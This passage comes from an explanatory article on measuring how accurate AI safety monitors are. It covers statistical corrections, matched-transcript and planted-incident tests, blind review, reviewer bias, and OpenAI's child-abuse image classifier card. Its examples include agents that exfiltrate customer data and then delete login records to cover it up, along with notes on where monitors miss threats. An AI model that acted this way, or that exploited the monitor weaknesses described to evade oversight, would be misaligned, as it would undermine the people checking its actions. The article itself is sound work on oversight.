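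They also calculate a margin of error that accounts for both the cases the model judged and the smaller set that people labelled to measure its error rates. They recommend labelling a few examples of each kind first, then adding more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. When threats are rare, most of the added examples would be harmless cases. In the example above, testing the monitor on only ten threats would add less uncertainty to the estimated base rate than testing it on 38,000 harmless cases, because errors in the hit rate have little effect on the estimate when there are few threats to miss.

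*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction in a study of scientific peer review, where a model judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The model's hit rate was 87.1% and its false alarm rate was 3.2%. At those rates, the correction lowers a raw figure of 5% to about 2% but hardly changes one of 20%.

The correction can also fail completely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a model to judge whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one set of films, people had labelled only three titles as missing from the catalogue, which was too few to measure one of the judge's error rates. Three of the four corrected figures were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects, and no formula can recover the number of threats from a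 monitor that never raises an alarm.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when the hit rate is barely above the false alarm rate. DeepSeek's two rates were only one percentage point apart under the suspicious wording described earlier. With a gap that small, an error of one point in the share flagged would move the estimated base rate by 100 points.

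An alternative called PPI++ starts from the share of threats that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it if the monitor flagged a larger or smaller share of that sample than of all cases. Suppose people find threats in 0.3% of the sample, and the monitor flagged 1.5% of the sample but 1.2% of all cases. The sample probably contained slightly too many threats by chance, so PPI++ lowers the estimate, perhaps to 0.24%. The size of the adjustment depends on how well the monitor's flags predict what people find.

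Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen estimate because PPI++ and similar methods can give wrong estimates when the labelled cases contain a different share of threats than the unlabelled ones. This is normally true of monitor tests, since developers add extra threats to them. But the Rogan–Gladen estimate assumes that the monitor's error rates stay the same outside the test, and a monitor that catches 90% of textbook attacks may catch far fewer new ones. If people can label a random sample of real traffic, PPI++ doesn't need that assumption.

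### Testing for exaggeration directly

Developers can also test for exaggeration by changing one feature of a case and measuring how much the monitor's probability changes. For example, they could write two transcripts in which an agent deletes the same login record, once when the disk is full and once just after the agent has copied customer data to an outside server. If the monitor gives both deletions an 80% chance of being a cover-up, its estimate doesn't account for the evidence about why the agent deleted the record.

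The matched transcripts should differ only in relevant evidence. If the harmful one is also longer, or mentions passwords more often, the monitor could be distinguishing them by length or wording instead. Developers can test for this with a third version that changes only an irrelevant detail, such as the engineer's name, which should leave the monitor's probability unchanged.

Planted incidents test the monitor during normal work, amid the volume and variety of real traffic. An operator who plants only attacks can measure the hit rate but not exaggeration, so some incidents should be harmless events that look alarming, such as an authorized scan for security flaws. The operator must keep a list of everything planted and exclude those incidents when calculating precision. Otherwise, a company that ran more drills would seem to have a more accurate monitor.

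A third method is to give the monitor the same log twice, once with neutral instructions and once with suspicious ones. Suppose it reports a 5% chance of tampering when asked what happened, and 40% when asked how the agent hid what it did. The suspicious wording has multiplied the odds by about 13. The developer should first run the neutral version several times, because a language model's answers can vary even with identical instructions.

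The added wording mustn't contain real evidence, because then a higher probability may be correct, for example if the instructions mention that someone stole the agent's password an hour earlier. A difference between the two answers also doesn't show which one is wrong. The 5% might be too low and the 40% accurate, so developers should run both versions on cases where they know the truth as well.

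### Hiding the monitor's verdict from reviewers

Reviewers who see a score before they read a case may adjust their verdict towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its own labels have this weakness, because the form people filled in showed the model's verdict. The agreement rate in such a study overstates how often people and the model would have agreed independently.

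The operator should hide the monitor's score from reviewers and mix flagged and unflagged cases in the queue. If every case is flagged, reviewers will know that the monitor found something even without seeing the score. The unflagged cases also provide the random sample needed to correct for verification bias.

An operator can measure how much seeing the score affects reviewers' decisions by showing it to some reviewers and not others. Suppose reviewers confirm 50 of 200 randomly chosen flags when the score is hidden, and 80 of another 200 when they can see that the monitor gave each one 90%. Seeing the score has raised the share confirmed from 25% to 40%. The operator should use the 25% figure to judge calibration, unless a further check shows that the extra 30 were real.

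In a blind review, reviewers can miss the one important line in a long transcript that the monitor's explanation might have pointed them to. They could instead record one verdict before seeing the explanation and another afterwards. Changing the verdict is justified if the explanation cites a command that the reviewer overlooked and can check, but not if it only describes the agent as deceptive.

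### Who decides what was a real threat?

Calibration studies usually treat reviewers' verdicts as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. Medical researchers face the same difficulty, and *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* acknowledges that the supposedly definitive test is often just the best available.

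When threats are rare, even a low rate of reviewer error can make a monitor look far more precise than it is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 flags are real threats, and reviewers confirm all 10 but also wrongly confirm 5% of the 990 harmless cases. They will confirm about 60 flags, so the monitor's precision will appear to be 6% when it is 1%. If the monitor had given each flag a 6% chance of being a real threat, it would look perfectly calibrated even though its estimate was six times too high. A second, independent review of the roughly 60 confirmed cases would take little time and remove many of these errors.

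Intent is harder to verify, because a second reviewer may have no better evidence than the first. Suppose reviewers agree that 40 of 100 flagged actions did damage. They agree that the agent meant to do harm in five of those cases and disagree about another 15. The monitor's precision is then 40% for damage and somewhere between 5% and 20% for intent. Publishing that range is more honest than having a senior reviewer settle the 15 disputed cases and then reporting one number.

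Developers can avoid most of these disputes by building test cases with a known cause, such as planted instructions. But an agent may ignore the planted instructions and do the same damage by mistake. Running the test again without them would show whether the instructions made the difference.

Reviewers may also benefit from finding threats. The experiment with forensic experts showed that people can score the same file differently depending on which side hired them. Suppose a monitor scores a group of cases at 60% although only 10% are threats, and the reviewers' budget depends on how many threats they confirm. If they confirm 60%, the monitor will look perfectly calibrated for that group on the reliability diagram. Blind review wouldn't help much, because the reviewers would already be biased.

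The best check is to test the reviewers as well, by slipping cases with known causes into their queue. If they confirm 30% of the planted harmless events as attacks, their verdicts are too unreliable to calibrate a monitor against. Reviewers who work for the company that built the AI agents may instead have an interest in dismissing threats, since every confirmed one is embarrassing. An operator could give the same cases to a security vendor and to the agents' developers, and send only the disputed ones to somebody with no stake in the answer.

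A reviewer that is a language model may favour models from the same company. The study of recommenders tested for this and found that its judge was no more lenient towards the model from the judge's own vendor. A part of the test that adjusted for differences between catalogues included only 14 of that model's titles, so it could have missed a modest bias.

### OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

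In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including AI-generated ones. It also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performed in tests (OpenAI, 2026). In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) consider this a rare step in a field where companies have relied on a few classifiers without knowing how accurate they are.

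The card covers tests on labelled images and tests on real traffic. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A flag from the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to be correct (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9).

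Doubling the precision could mean an increase from 5% to 10%, which still leaves reviewers with nine false alarms in every ten flags, or from 40% to 80%, which leaves them with two. The comparison also doesn't establish the hit rate. By checking what each classifier flags, reviewers can confirm that two classifiers find the same number of abusive images, but not how many both missed.

Companies that tried the classifier early provided more direct figures. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, a video company, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures aren't comparable, because the first covers only the highest scores and the second may depend on the company's own rules for banning users. Neither figure predicts the classifier's precision on a service where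 abusive images are ten times rarer.

The labelled images revealed a problem that an overall average would have hidden. The main detection signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The share it missed was therefore 2.5 to 4 times as large as for those groups. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that this matters in practice only if the test images resemble real ones, but argue that OpenAI should investigate the cause. They can't tell whether rival classifiers do better, because the other developers don't publish such figures.

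Companies have reasons not to publish how well their monitors perform. Rodriguez and colleagues mention fear of criticism and legal liability. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* points out that fewer than five commercial classifiers of this kind exist, so sellers face little pressure to publish. Details of what a monitor misses could also help people evade it, but a company can give those details to an outside evaluator and still publish the totals.

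### Figures that a monitor's owner should publish

- The number of cases watched, the threshold, and the share flagged at each stage.
- The precision on real traffic, without drills and planted cases, and the number of flags reviewed.
- For each range of scores, the number of cases reviewed and the share that were real threats.
- The false alarm rate, with its upper bound and a description of the harmless cases tested.
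- The hit rate for each kind of threat, with the number of known threats tested.
- The number of unflagged cases reviewed, how the owner chose them, and the threats found.
- The change in scores when the instructions become more suspicious but the evidence stays the same.
- Who the reviewers work for, whether they saw the monitor's verdict, and how often they disagreed about harm and about intent.
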